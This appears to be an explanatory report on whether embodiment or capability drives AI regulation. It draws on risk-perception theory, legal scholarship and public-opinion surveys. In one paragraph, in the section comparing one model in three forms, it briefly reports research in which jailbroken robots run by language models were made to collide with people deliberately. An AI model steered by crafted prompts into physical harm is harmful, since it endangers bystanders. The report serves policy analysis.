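# Does physical embodiment drive AI regulation more than capability does?

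## What the question asks and how it could be answered

Automated systems came under regulation at very different times. In many countries, owners of all but the lightest drones have to register, and in places such as California, a company needs a permit before it runs a driverless car on public roads. For years, a company could release a new chatbot or coding assistant without such requirements. That gap has narrowed. Freshfields' *Embodied AI decoded #1* (2026), a law firm's overview of the rules for robots, also lists several laws that apply to software without a body. They include the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI systems into tiers by risk; California's SB 53, which covers developers of the largest models; and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

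Why machines were regulated first is open to dispute. Perhaps people demand rules for robots because they can see them and picture them going wrong, in which case the body itself is the cause. Or perhaps the rules come from something that accompanies a body: the power to injure, agencies and statutes already in place for cars and aircraft, pressure from organised groups, or what the system can do. The answer matters in practice because, if visibility leads to rules, regulators may be spending their effort on machines that look dangerous while larger risks come from software that nobody can see.

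### Terms

An *embodied system* is an AI or automated system that senses and acts through its own physical machine, such as a drone, a car or a robot. *Disembodied software*, such as a chatbot, a credit score or a coding agent, acts only through screens, networks or decisions.

Researchers often use a narrower definition. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, place embodied AI where classical robots overlap with agentic AI, which is software that pursues a goal over many steps with some independence. (They add that the term is partly a marketing device.) A factory arm that only repeats one weld falls outside their definition, and so do most robots. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, put the number of industrial robots in use at around 5 million, mostly built for a single task, compared with a projected 82,000 or so humanoids shipping in 2026. The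 wider definition suits a question about law, because legislators wrote many of the relevant rules for machines with very little AI.

Whether a system counts as embodied depends on how it acts, regardless of where it causes damage. For example, a hacking program that cuts the power to a hospital is disembodied software, even though it may kill people.

*Capability* is the range and difficulty of the tasks a system can do, and how far it can do them without a person. The second part matters a good deal for robots. *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype* (Black, 2026) reports that humanoids doing backflips in videos are usually controlled remotely by a person or following a routine that engineers programmed in advance. A viewer frightened by such a video is reacting to something other than capability.

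*Risk* is how likely a harm is, multiplied by how bad it would be. Suppose a fleet of delivery robots kills one person every year, while a software system has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 20,000. The expected number of deaths per year is one from the robots and twenty from the software. But the software kills nobody in 999 years out of 1,000, on average, so counting recent victims would usually make the robots seem like the greater risk.

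A *legal trigger* is the fact that brings a system under a rule, such as its weight, its shape, its use or the amount of computing used to train it. A trigger can apply mostly to systems with bodies without mentioning bodies. Freshfields explains that many robots will fall into the AI Act's high-risk tier, though "not because they are robotics per se". The tier depends on what the system does and on which other laws already cover the product. For example, an AI component in a medical device can be high-risk because the law on medical devices covers that device.

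### How strict a rule is

*Strictness* is how much a rule demands of the people who build or run a system. From least to most, the steps are roughly these:

1. No rule.
2. Liability after harm: an injured person can sue, and the company pays if it loses.
3. Disclosure: the company must tell users or the public something, for instance that they are talking to a machine.
4. Incident reporting: the company must tell an authority when something goes wrong.
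5. Self-certified standards: the company checks its own product against a standard and signs for the result.
6. Approval before use: an outside body has to agree first.
7. A ban.

The order is only rough. Where juries award large sums, the prospect of a lawsuit may restrain a company more than a duty to publish a document does. A ban on one narrow use can also affect fewer systems than a disclosure rule for every chatbot. Legal terms do not always match a single step, either. The "conformity assessment" that EU product law requires before sale is sometimes done by the manufacturer and sometimes by an outside body, so the term can refer to step five or step six.

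Many official documents on AI belong on step one. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, distinguishes binding legislation from voluntary, unenforced instruments such as the risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute. Liu also proposes a test for whether a government has responded to a technology in substance. It must have changed an enforceable duty, opened a formal review, or provided funding or other material support. Statements and preliminary consultations do not count, so a minister's speech about killer robots would be evidence of attention but not of regulation.

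Dates need the same care, because a law may pass years before anyone has to obey it. The AI Act became law in 2024, but Liu gives the start of its main high-risk duties as 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses, including hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that safety law already covers. The duties therefore apply to the software before the machines. But the machines are already subject to older product law, so a researcher who looked only at the AI Act would misjudge which group faces stricter rules today.

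### Three links in the chain

The worry about misdirected regulators is really three claims, and each can be tested separately:

1. A body raises fear or attention.
2. Fear or attention produces rules.
3. Those rules leave larger risks with less attention.

The worry is justified only if all three claims are true. Someone who gives each claim a 70% chance, and treats them as independent, should give all three together about a 34% chance.

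The claim that bodies raise fear is the easiest to study. Researchers can ask people what they are afraid of, or describe the same decision to two groups and include a robot in only one group's version. The claim is false if people are as uneasy about chatbots as about machines that move.

To show that fear produces rules, a study would also have to show that the attention came before the rule and that legislators would not have passed the rule anyway. Perlo and colleagues forecast that "headline-grabbing breakthroughs or threats" could quickly push embodied AI up policy agendas. That forecast would need to be checked against cases where the headlines came and no rule followed.

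The claim about neglected risks is the hardest to establish. It requires an estimate of which risks are larger, which is contested for anything rare or new, and evidence that effort spent on machines would otherwise have gone to software. That is doubtful for a specialised agency. Engineers at the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, would not be examining chatbots if driverless cars had never existed. It is more plausible for legislators and newspaper readers, who have limited time to divide between the two subjects.

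Physical embodiment could also lead to regulation without fear playing a part. Officials who only counted injuries might still regulate self-driving cars first. The answer to the title question would then be yes, at least in part, but the worry about distraction would have little basis.

### Why a plain comparison cannot settle it

A count showing more rules for robots than for software would not help us decide between the rival explanations, because they all predict that result.

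Embodiment is hard to separate from other factors that could drive regulation. Perlo and colleagues sort the risks of embodied AI into physical, informational, economic and social kinds, but most of the risks they list also arise with ordinary software, including privacy violations, misinformation, lost jobs, bias and unclear liability. The clearest risk that a body adds is direct physical harm, since these systems "can hit, cut, bump, maim, attack, and more". Embodied systems also tend to fall under an existing regulator. Freshfields notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute and leaves embodied AI to sector agencies, such as the road-safety regulator for automated vehicles and the Food and Drug Administration for medical devices. These agencies can often extend rules they already have, whereas a legislature facing a new kind of software may have to write rules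 from scratch.

Not everyone agrees that robots are heavily regulated. Perlo and colleagues see an "alarming policy vacuum" on the safety of embodied AI. Liu rejects the word "vacuum" but argues that governments are falling behind, mainly because no instrument tracks where robots are deployed and what happens to the workers around them. Both write mainly about newer robots that run on general AI models, and neither denies that cars and factory machines have long had rules. The answer may therefore depend on whether the comparison starts from drones and driverless cars or from humanoids.

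### One model in three forms

Comparing the same software in different hardware helps answer the question, and real systems now make this comparison possible. Rao (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics*, describes a general-purpose Google model that controls a four-legged robot after practice in simulation, and a simple arm with no task-specific training. In other designs, a second system controls the limbs. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* presents a model that processes video, talks with people and plans the steps of a task, then passes each movement to a vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions into motion. The planning model can also use Google Search, much as an assistant on a phone would. Changing the body is also getting easier. Google DeepMind (2026) offers a smaller action model that adapts to a new robot with a few hours of data.

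Imagine, then, one language model as a phone app, inside a toy, and steering a small wheeled robot in the European Union.

| Form | Capability | Risk | Applicable law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone app | Talks, advises, searches the web | Bad advice and leaked data; injury only through what a person does next | AI Act duties to be open with users, and documentation duties on the model's developer |
| Toy | The same conversation, by voice | The same, with a child as the user and a microphone in the bedroom | The same, plus toy-safety law |
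| Wheeled robot | Can also travel, push and carry, less reliably than it talks | Adds collisions, and a malicious instruction can become a physical act | The AI Act duties, plus machinery-safety law, and vehicle rules if it drives in traffic |

The toy has a body and the app does not, but their capabilities are almost the same. If regulators treat them differently, capability is a poor explanation, although the age of the user might be a good one. The toy and the wheeled robot differ in nearly every respect, so a stricter rule for the robot could come from its additional abilities, the harm it can do, or existing machinery law.

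The entry about malicious instructions is based on experiments. Perlo and colleagues cite research in which robots run by language models could be jailbroken, meaning that crafted prompts got the model past its safety limits, and made to do things such as deliberately collide with people. Newer models are better at resisting such prompts. On a Google DeepMind test of hundreds of disguised requests to robots, Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of the time, against 82% for the earlier Gemini Robotics ER 2, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report. So the same robot body can pose quite different risks depending on which model runs it.

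### What the systems could do in late 2026

By late 2026, general-purpose software was more capable than the robots it could control. In Rao's main example, the model had to throw away a soda can. It built a physics simulation of a pedal bin, rehearsed stepping on the pedal, and used two other agents to check the position of the foot and hand before the real robot let go. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's most capable action model in November. The model succeeded 93% of the time at closing a toolbox lid, 75% at taking down a hanging mug, and 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan (智东西, 2026, *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%*). The model it replaced had scored 0%, 29% and 0% on the same tasks. On working Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid sorted parts with 96% success, though 凤凰网 points out that Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials. The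 robot maker Figure reported that its humanoids finished 56% of household-task trials in 30 unfamiliar homes (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). These rates are far below what a hospital or a home needs. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day still makes 100 mistakes a day.

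Each kind of evidence can answer only part of the question. Theories offer predictions, which have to be checked against what happened. Surveys can measure what people fear, but not whether those fears lead to laws. Experiments can isolate the effect of a body on participants, though a parliament can't be tested this way. Legal texts show what triggers a rule but seldom the motive behind it. Matched cases can rule out an explanation, but there are few of them. Counts of harm and attention can reveal a mismatch between the two, but they leave out disasters that haven't happened yet.

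## Theories of why machines with bodies attract rules

### Dread and unfamiliarity

Since the 1970s, psychologists have asked people to score hazards on rating scales. Slides from Decision Research, which the psychologist Paul Slovic co-founded, describe people scoring each hazard from 1 to 7 on questions such as whether people face it voluntarily, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether they can control it, and how new it is. The slides show that raters dread nuclear power far more than X-rays, though both expose people to radiation.

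Many of the scores are correlated. For example, people who call a hazard uncontrollable usually call it catastrophic too. Slovic and his colleagues used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups scales that rise and fall together, to reduce more than 50,000 ratings to a few factors. Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) focuses on two of them. *Dread* covers hazards that seem uncontrollable, involuntary, catastrophic and deadly. *Unfamiliarity*, which Slovic called "unknown risk", covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, slow to show their effects and poorly understood by science. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted it regulated, and dread predicted this better than unfamiliarity did.

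A heavy machine moving among pedestrians should score high on dread, one of Slovic's two factors in risk perception, because it can kill people who never chose to be near it. A hidden algorithm should score higher than a visible robot on the other factor, unfamiliarity, because people cannot observe it. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), an analysis of US survey data, applies Slovic's scheme to AI in general and describes AI as high in novelty and low in perceived control, without mentioning a body. We therefore can't predict from Slovic's two factors whether people will fear robots more than software.

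According to *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), researchers have found for many technologies that people see the useful ones as safer. Many people rely on a chatbot for their work, but very few have a humanoid robot at home. Robots could seem more dangerous for that reason alone. If so, the difference should shrink as robots become useful.

Psychologists also disagree about whether dread is mainly a feeling or mainly an estimate of how bad the consequences would be. Someone who dreads a driverless truck may have thought about what a truck can do to a person. A survey that measures only dread can't separate that reasoning from a gut reaction to a moving machine.

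### How a scare becomes a law

Individual fear does not produce legislation by itself. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) argued that risks experts consider minor often cause strong public concern because people, news media and institutions can strengthen or weaken the signal from a hazard as they pass it on. The economist Kuran and the legal scholar Sunstein (1999) followed this process through to the passage of a statute in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*.

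The theory starts with the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. It helps explain why people overestimate deaths from accidents and underestimate deaths from strokes and asthma. The habit becomes a cascade when people influence one another. People who know little about a danger take others' alarm as evidence, while doubters keep quiet to avoid disapproval. Each new expression of alarm makes the danger easier to recall, so more people join in. Activists, officials or companies who set off this process on purpose are called "availability entrepreneurs", though many sincerely believe in the danger.

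Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York. It went through four steps:

1. **A vivid event.** A chemical company had filled an old canal with more than 21,000 tons of waste, and the city later built houses and a school there. The canal overflowed in 1976, after years of heavy rain. Local newspapers carried stories of burned children and black sludge, although the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) judged the water safe to drink.
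2. **Repetition.** Lois Gibbs, a resident, went from door to door with a petition, and her group later took a child's coffin to the state capitol to stay in the news. Someone leaked a study that had found chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents, and the *New York Times* put it on the front page before the EPA's peer review. Other scientists later discredited it.
3. **Political reward.** New York's governor, in a close race for re-election, agreed to move 239 families at the state's expense. In May 1980 residents held two EPA officials hostage. The next day President Carter, who was fighting for his party's nomination, ordered the relocation of 700 more families.
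4. **A rule.** Later in 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up waste sites. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion.

In Kuran and Sunstein's reading of the evidence, nobody has shown that Love Canal posed a significant risk to anyone.

The hazard at Love Canal was buried and mostly invisible, but the story that spread had a place, a villain and sick children. Software can lead to such stories too, for instance when parents find the messages a chatbot sent their child before the child's suicide. Machines with bodies probably lead to vivid stories more often, because a crash leaves wreckage and often a video. But a vivid story doesn't require a body, so the cascade theory only partly supports the idea that visible machines attract rules.

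The example also shows how hard it is to prove that publicity caused a law. The EPA had been working on a draft before the news coverage of 1978. Kuran and Sunstein consider the publicity crucial to the law's passage, and they may well be right, but nobody can observe what Congress would have done in 1980 without Love Canal.

A more general weakness is that the theory is compatible with almost any outcome. Kuran and Sunstein say that the same facts can support very different beliefs, depending on whether a cascade starts, and they point out that the French largely accept nuclear power while many Americans fear it. The theory could explain why governments regulated drones early, but it could have explained a delay equally well. Testing it requires a comparison that includes scares that didn't lead to regulation.

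Kuran and Sunstein add in a footnote that the same social pressures can suppress concern about serious dangers, which can account for many premature deaths. Regulators could neglect software for this reason, but the cause would then be people's silence about software, which would have this effect even if nobody had ever worried about robots.

### Calo and Balkin on what makes robots different

Legal scholars have asked whether robots differ from earlier technology in ways that matter to courts. In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, Calo (2015) defines a robot as an object or system that senses the world, processes what it senses, and acts. Acting, in his sense, requires changing the surroundings directly, so a laptop with a camera doesn't qualify because it only informs its user. Calo was writing about commercial machines that existed or soon would. According to *Robotics and the law*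 (2015), a University of Washington news article about his work, he dismissed talk of Terminators early on.

Calo names three qualities that set robots apart:

- *Embodiment*: a robot has a physical presence, so its software can injure people and damage property.
- *Emergence*: a robot can do useful things that nobody specifically programmed or predicted.
- *Social valence*: people respond to robots more as they would to living things than to objects.

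Courts have the most trouble when embodiment and emergence combine. Suppose a delivery robot works out a new way to carry a parcel and badly injures someone by doing so. Criminal courts ask what the defendant intended or knew, and civil courts ask what the defendant should have foreseen. The owner may have neither intended nor foreseen the injury. There is then a victim but no obvious wrongdoer, and Calo observes that courts are more reluctant to leave a victim uncompensated when the harm is physical.

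In *The Path of Robotics Law*, Balkin (2015) replied that technologies have no essential qualities, because their important features depend on how people use them. He wrote that, thirty years earlier, people might have said a cell phone's essence was making calls away from home.

Balkin then considers each of Calo's qualities. On embodiment, he notes that a laptop also has a body and can break a toe if someone drops it. He argues that robots pose a new problem because they run programs and interact with their surroundings, which software also does. Emergence doesn't require a body either. Trading algorithms can destabilise securities markets, which Balkin thinks could be catastrophic even without physical harm. On social valence, robots may seem alive because they move, but AI systems may seem alive because they speak, and people have associated humanity with speech far more than with movement.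 Balkin's example was a film about a man who falls in love with an operating system, and fluent chatbots have since made his point much stronger.

Balkin's most important argument here is that physical injury stands out to lawyers because judges and Congress had already limited liability for most other harm that digital technology causes. If he is right, the body matters largely because of decisions people made about software in the 1980s and 1990s.

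Calo's and Balkin's views are closer than their wording makes them seem. Calo treats "acting" as a matter of degree. He imagines a room with a projected human figure that talks to visitors and orders takeaway on credit, and he thinks it would be arbitrary to deny that this system acts on the world. The two differ mainly over the future. Calo expects physical harm to upset the compromises that courts and legislators made for the internet, while Balkin expects the boundary between robots and other AI to blur.

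If legislators regulate robots because the machines seem alive, as the social valence theory holds, many rules should be about human likeness. Weng and Pagallo (2024), in *Introduction to the Law, Policy, and Regulation for Human–Robot Interaction*, report that current and proposed rules for robots interacting with people do not focus on the robots' human-like or expressive abilities, though a few laws define robots by their shape. They also cite a California law that forbids using online bots to make sales by misleading customers about the bots' artificial identity. They want a similar law for physical robots, so on this problem software was regulated first.

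### Injury and information in US law

Balkin's argument depends on several American legal doctrines, most of which Calo describes as they stood in 2015. Lawsuits against chatbot companies have since tested some of them.

The *economic loss doctrine* usually prevents people who have lost only money from suing in tort, the branch of law that compensates people for wrongs outside a contract. They have to rely on whatever their contract promises instead. In 1994 a federal appeals court used the doctrine to block a claim against IBM over lost data. But courts have allowed tort claims to proceed when faulty software injured someone. A programming error in a car's brakes could therefore cost its maker millions of dollars, while a similar error in a spreadsheet could cost very little.

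Courts also distinguish products from services and information. A person injured by a defective product can generally recover from the commercial seller without proving negligence, a rule called strict liability. Someone who provides a service, such as advice, is usually liable only if they were negligent. American courts have generally treated only tangible things as products. In a 1991 case, two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. The court held that the information in the book was not a product and ruled against them.

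The mushroom case suggests that bodily injury alone does not explain the law. The injuries were severe, but they came from information that the readers chose to act on. The manufacturer of a kitchen robot that picked and cooked the same mushrooms would probably have been in a much worse legal position. So the directness of the harm seems to matter as well as its type, and directness is closer to what people mean by embodiment.

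Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online platforms from being treated as the publisher of what their users post. If a user commits fraud through Facebook, the victim generally cannot hold Facebook responsible. Calo thought Congress would find it hard to give robot makers a similar immunity, since robots can injure people and the free-speech reasons for Section 230 hardly apply to robots. The immunity also fits chatbots poorly, because it covers information that someone else provided and a chatbot generates its own replies.

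*Speech protection* is the hardest of these limits to change. The First Amendment restricts government control of speech, but scholars dispute how far it covers software output. Calo contrasts Tim Wu, who argues that courts do not normally protect mere tools, with Stuart Benjamin, who thinks algorithms may force a fundamental rethinking of the subject. A rule about what a chatbot may tell voters would invite a constitutional challenge that a speed limit for delivery robots would not. Calo also points out that physical harms such as arson, unlike bad speech, cannot be answered with more of the same.

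Together these doctrines explain why American software companies had less to fear from lawsuits than machine makers did. They do less to explain registration and permit requirements, which legislatures and agencies impose rather than courts. Legislators can also change most of these doctrines. Congress could repeal Section 230, and the European Union's 2024 directive on product liability counts software as a product. Europe also had safety rules for machinery long before the AI Act, without Section 230 or the First Amendment, so the American doctrines cannot be the main reason that machines were regulated first everywhere.

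Older categories may influence new rules more loosely, through analogy. According to a Jotwell review of an article on robots by Neil Richards and William Smart, lawyers understand a new technology by relating it to something they already know, and the metaphor they choose determines the direction the law takes. In the review's example, courts had to decide what a wiretap resembled before they could apply the constitutional rules on searches. A driverless car resembles an ordinary car, and officials know which agency handles cars. A chatbot might resemble a book, an adviser, a toy or a friend, and each comparison leads to different rules or to none.

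### Finding and seizing a machine

Governments also have a practical reason to regulate machines first, which has little to do with how dangerous the machines are. A vehicle has a location, an owner and a serial number. An inspector can examine it, customs officers can stop it at a border, and the police can tow it away. Calo says that data faces "few natural barriers to dissemination", and both corporate laboratories and teenagers at home can write code. Banning a program may achieve little if thousands of people have already copied it. A government that was equally worried about a robot and a program might therefore require a permit for the robot and settle for disclosure rules or liability for the program.

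However, inspecting a robot's body reveals little about what it will do. Calo notes that a minor change in code can make two robots with the same hardware behave very differently. Balkin foresaw self-driving cars that download updates without their owners' knowledge, which could make an approval out of date within a day. Some machines are also hard to trace. A small drone that a hobbyist builds from parts has no serial number unless the hobbyist adds one.

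Some software, however, is easy to find. Training the largest AI models takes data centres full of specialised chips, and most people reach a popular chatbot through servers run by one well-known company. Officials know which company to inspect. The practical argument therefore works best for programs that people can download and run themselves, and it is a weak reason to leave large commercial services alone.

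### Five explanations and what would count against them

These theories lead to five rival explanations of why machines with bodies attracted rules early. The *salience explanation* is that people see, picture and fear them. The *bodily-harm explanation* is that machines can injure people directly. The *inherited-law explanation* is that agencies and statutes for cars, aircraft and machinery already existed. The *organised-interest explanation* is that rules follow pressure from groups such as unions, security officials, parents or industry. The *capability explanation* is that rules follow what a system can do, whether or not it has a body.

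| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | Rules follow publicity. Frightening machines get rules before they hurt many people, and dull ones of equal danger do not. | Years of alarming coverage with no rule, or strict rules for software that few people had heard of |
| Bodily harm | Strictness rises with weight, speed and closeness to people, whatever the machine looks like. Software that can directly cause injury gets similar rules. | Strict rules for machines that can barely hurt anyone, or weak rules for software that injures people |
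| Inherited law | A new system gets the rules of its closest older relative. Machines without one wait as long as software does, and software in an already regulated trade gets rules early. | A strict new regime where no agency or statute existed, or inaction by an agency that clearly had the power to act |
| Organised interest | The same technology gets different rules in places where different groups are powerful. | Similar rules everywhere, whoever lobbied, or strict rules that no organised group wanted |
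| Capability | Rules tighten as systems do harder tasks with less human help. One model gets the same treatment in an app, a toy and a robot. | Strict rules for simple machines alongside weak rules for far more capable software |

Embodiment could therefore drive regulation in different ways. Having a body matters directly under the salience and bodily-harm explanations, but under the inherited-law explanation it matters because of what governments already regulated. On that account, if twentieth-century governments had built agencies to license statisticians and had not regulated the roads, credit-scoring software might now need a permit and driverless cars might not.

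Some of the explanations are difficult to separate. Kuran and Sunstein's availability entrepreneurs are often organised groups, and they make a danger more salient. A union that shows legislators a video of a robot crash therefore fits both the lobbying and the salience explanations. The most informative cases involve only one of these factors, such as a shocking crash in a place with no active lobby, or a successful lobbying campaign against a machine that has never been in the news.

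The bodily harm and inherited law explanations are also hard to separate, because legislators created many of the older agencies after machines had killed people. An agency that regulates driverless cars because it already regulated cars may be continuing an earlier generation's response to injuries. Very light drones can help test the two explanations because they can do little damage but fly in airspace that aviation authorities already control. Strict rules for them would favour inherited law, while an exemption by weight would favour bodily harm. Home robots offer the reverse test, since some are strong enough to hurt people but no agency is specifically responsible for homes.

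Several explanations can apply to the same law at different stages. A frightening accident may persuade legislators to act this year rather than in five years, while which agency already exists determines whether they require a permit, a report or a label.

### Whether stricter rules for bodies make sense

One could defend stricter rules for machines with bodies without considering headlines at all. The injuries they cause, such as a broken spine, can be permanent, whereas a bank can refund a wrong charge. They can also injure people who never agreed to any terms of service, such as a pedestrian hit by a driverless car.

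Kuran and Sunstein list irreversible and involuntary risks among those the public is least willing to accept. Although they criticize public scares, they don't think officials should dismiss these preferences. They want officials to defer to scientists on how large a danger is, and to the public's considered judgement on how much different kinds of danger matter. Part of what Slovic measured as dread may therefore be a reasonable moral view. For example, a person can know how few people delivery robots injure and still object to that risk more than to risks they choose themselves, because someone else imposes it.

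One difficulty with this explanation is that software can also cause irreversible harm and expose people to risks they didn't consent to. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws on earlier work that treats tangibility, reversibility, severity and geographic scale as separate dimensions of harm. A leak of medical records, for example, does intangible harm, but the records can't be made private again. A loan applicant may have no more say over a lender's scoring software than a pedestrian has over a passing car. A trained worker beside a fenced factory robot, by contrast, knows about the danger and is paid to be there. A rule aimed at irreversible and involuntary harm would cover a good deal of software and might be less strict for some robots.

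The case for regulating machines with bodies more strictly is weakest where copying software multiplies its harm. If 10,000 delivery robots each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of seriously injuring somebody in a year, the expected total is ten injuries. If a chatbot has 200 million users, and for each of them a one-in-a-million yearly chance of contributing to a serious injury, the expected total is 200. A regulator who compared the risk from each robot with the risk to each user would consider the robots a thousand times more dangerous, even though the chatbot would be expected to contribute to twenty times as many injuries.

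Copying affects robots too, since one faulty update can reach every car in a fleet overnight. But a manufacturer has to build and sell each car, which limits how fast the danger can spread. Copying also lets a company that runs its chatbot on its own servers correct a fault for every user within hours, though nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. The argument from scale is strongest for downloadable software and for harm that happens too quickly for a correction to help.

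Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the strong form of precaution, which regulates everything strictly until someone proves it safe, gives no direction because every choice creates some risk, including the choice to do nothing. Human drivers will go on hurting people if a government keeps driverless cars off the road, and some patients will get no advice if it blocks a medical chatbot. Regulators have to estimate the risks on each side, and their conclusions may differ for individual rules and for budgets. A government could reasonably require approval for every model of delivery robot and still assign most of its AI specialists to software.

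## What surveys show about fear of robots, driverless cars and chatbots

### Eight uses of AI, one group of people

If having a body makes an AI system more frightening, people should worry more about robots and driverless cars than about software. Most polls can't test this because they cover only one kind of system. *How do people feel about AI?*, a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, covers both. In October and November 2024, the two British research institutes asked each of 3,513 UK residents about the same eight uses of AI.

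Respondents rated how beneficial each use would be and, separately, how much it concerned them. The researchers subtracted each person's concern rating from their benefit rating, so an average score above zero means that people see more benefit than cause for concern. The table shows six of the eight uses.

| Use | Has a body | Had heard of it | See a benefit | Are concerned | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
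| Driverless cars | Yes | 93% | 45% | 75% | Below zero |
| Mental health chatbots | No | 25% | 36% | 63% | −0.56 |
| Assessing eligibility for welfare benefits | No | 18% | 47% | 59% | Below zero |
| Robotic care assistants | Yes | 24% | 55% | 58% | −0.07 |
| General-purpose language models, such as ChatGPT | No | 61% | 63% | 47% | 0.38 |
| Facial recognition in policing | No | 90% | 91% | 39% | 1.17 |

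The other two uses were software that estimates a patient's cancer risk from a scan and software that predicts whether someone will repay a loan. Both had positive scores, and the cancer software had the highest of all, at 1.34.

The Ada Lovelace Institute concludes that people are more concerned about robotics than about other technologies. A simple average of the figures in the table supports this, with concern at 66.5% for the two machines and 52% for the four kinds of software.

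But driverless cars account for most of that difference. Care robots worry slightly fewer people than mental health chatbots do, and about as many as welfare software does. Concern about the four software uses ranges from 39% to 63%, a 24-point spread, which is wider than the gap between the averages for machines and software.

Care robots and mental health chatbots are the most informative pair to compare. Both look after vulnerable people, and only about a quarter of respondents had heard of either. The robot would do physical tasks in hospitals and nursing homes, so it could drop or crush someone, while the chatbot can only talk. Yet the chatbot worried more people, by five points, and its net score was much lower, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the body were the main source of concern. Some people may find it more acceptable for a machine to lift a patient than to counsel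 one, but that would still be a judgement about the use.

General-purpose language models and mental health chatbots can run on the same underlying software, yet respondents' levels of concern about them differ by 16 points. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that respondents may not have known that the two can share software.

Because the survey covered only two machines, the average for robotics depends heavily on which ones the researchers picked. If they had asked about robot vacuum cleaners instead of driverless cars, the average would probably have been much lower.

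### Being well known and being feared

The salience explanation depends on people fearing what they can picture. Across the six uses, however, having heard of a technology is almost unrelated to being worried about it. Driverless cars fit the idea that people worry more about better-known uses. But police facial recognition worried the fewest people, even though 90% had heard of it, and welfare software worried a majority despite being the least known.

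The researchers also compared individuals, allowing for differences such as age, education and income. For six of the eight uses, including both machines, people who had heard of the technology were more likely to think its benefits outweighed their concerns. This is only weak evidence against the salience explanation, because people can have heard of driverless cars without picturing a crash, and those who like technology may be more likely to read about it.

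Invisible software can cause widespread concern among people who expect its mistakes to harm them. Among Black respondents, 57% were concerned about police facial recognition, compared with 39% of the public, and 71% were concerned about welfare software, compared with 59% of the public.

Concern about software has also grown quickly. *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), the first edition of the survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, covered 17 uses of AI, and the second edition repeated six of them. Of those six, only driverless cars had a negative score in 2022–23. Two years later, welfare software and care robots also had negative scores. Concern about welfare software rose from 44% to 59%. The researchers treat these trends as only indicative because the two samples differed in make-up and the first left out Northern Ireland.

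### Reasons for worrying

The Ada Lovelace Institute also gave respondents a list of possible concerns about each use and let them choose any number. If the bodily-harm explanation is right, injury should be among the concerns chosen most often for machines.

- **Driverless cars:** 69% worried that the cars would not always work, 66% that it would be hard to know who is responsible for a mistake, and 54% about job losses. Only 42% thought the cars would cause more accidents than human drivers, while 34% expected fewer accidents.
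- **Care robots:** 82% worried that patients would miss out on human contact. Far fewer, 59%, worried that the robots could hurt people.
- **Mental health chatbots:** 68% worried about isolation, and 62% about misleading advice with harmful consequences.

Injury clearly matters to people, but the most common worry about both the care robot and the mental health chatbot was that a machine would replace a person. Nearly equal shares feared physical harm from the robot and harmful advice from the chatbot. The lists of worries differed for each use, so small differences between uses mean little. A person who ticked "unreliable" for a driverless car may also have been thinking of a crash.

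Worries about jobs depend partly on politics. NatCen, whose panel supplied the respondents, reports that 62% of left-wing respondents feared job losses from care robots, against 44% of right-wing ones. For driverless cars, the figures were 60% and 47%. In November, *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026) reported a poll in which job losses were also Britons' biggest fear about driverless cars. A union could organise around that fear, so it is more relevant to the organised-interest explanation than to salience. The same fear would apply to software that replaced office workers.

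### What Americans picture when they think of AI

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, measured salience more directly. In February 2026 it asked 5,119 US adults to name the first type of AI that came to mind (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Respondents answered in their own words, and researchers grouped the answers. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%. Robots and science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator*, accounted for 8%, images and videos for 7%, and generative AI and language models for 6%. Fewer than 0.5% named driverless cars.

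If regulators followed what people associate with the term "AI", they would now start with chatbots. This is probably a recent change. Pew Research Center had not previously asked what people associate with the term, but its *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) reports that the share of adults who had heard a lot about chatbots rose from 28% in August 2024 to 44% in February 2026. Legislators wrote many of the rules for drones and driverless cars long before then, so the 2026 survey doesn't show what people pictured when those rules passed.

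The answer also doesn't show what frightens people. Someone who used ChatGPT that morning may name it first without worrying about it. People may also be alarmed by driverless cars but think of them as a kind of car and never connect them with the word "AI".

Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, reports that 71% would be uncomfortable riding in one, including 43% who would be "not at all" comfortable. The same respondents also worried about a risk that doesn't involve a body: 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure. The matching figures are a coincidence, and the questions differ too much to rank one fear above the other. Still, it's hard to argue from these answers that Americans are uneasy only about machines that move.

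### Ten years of fear about driverless cars

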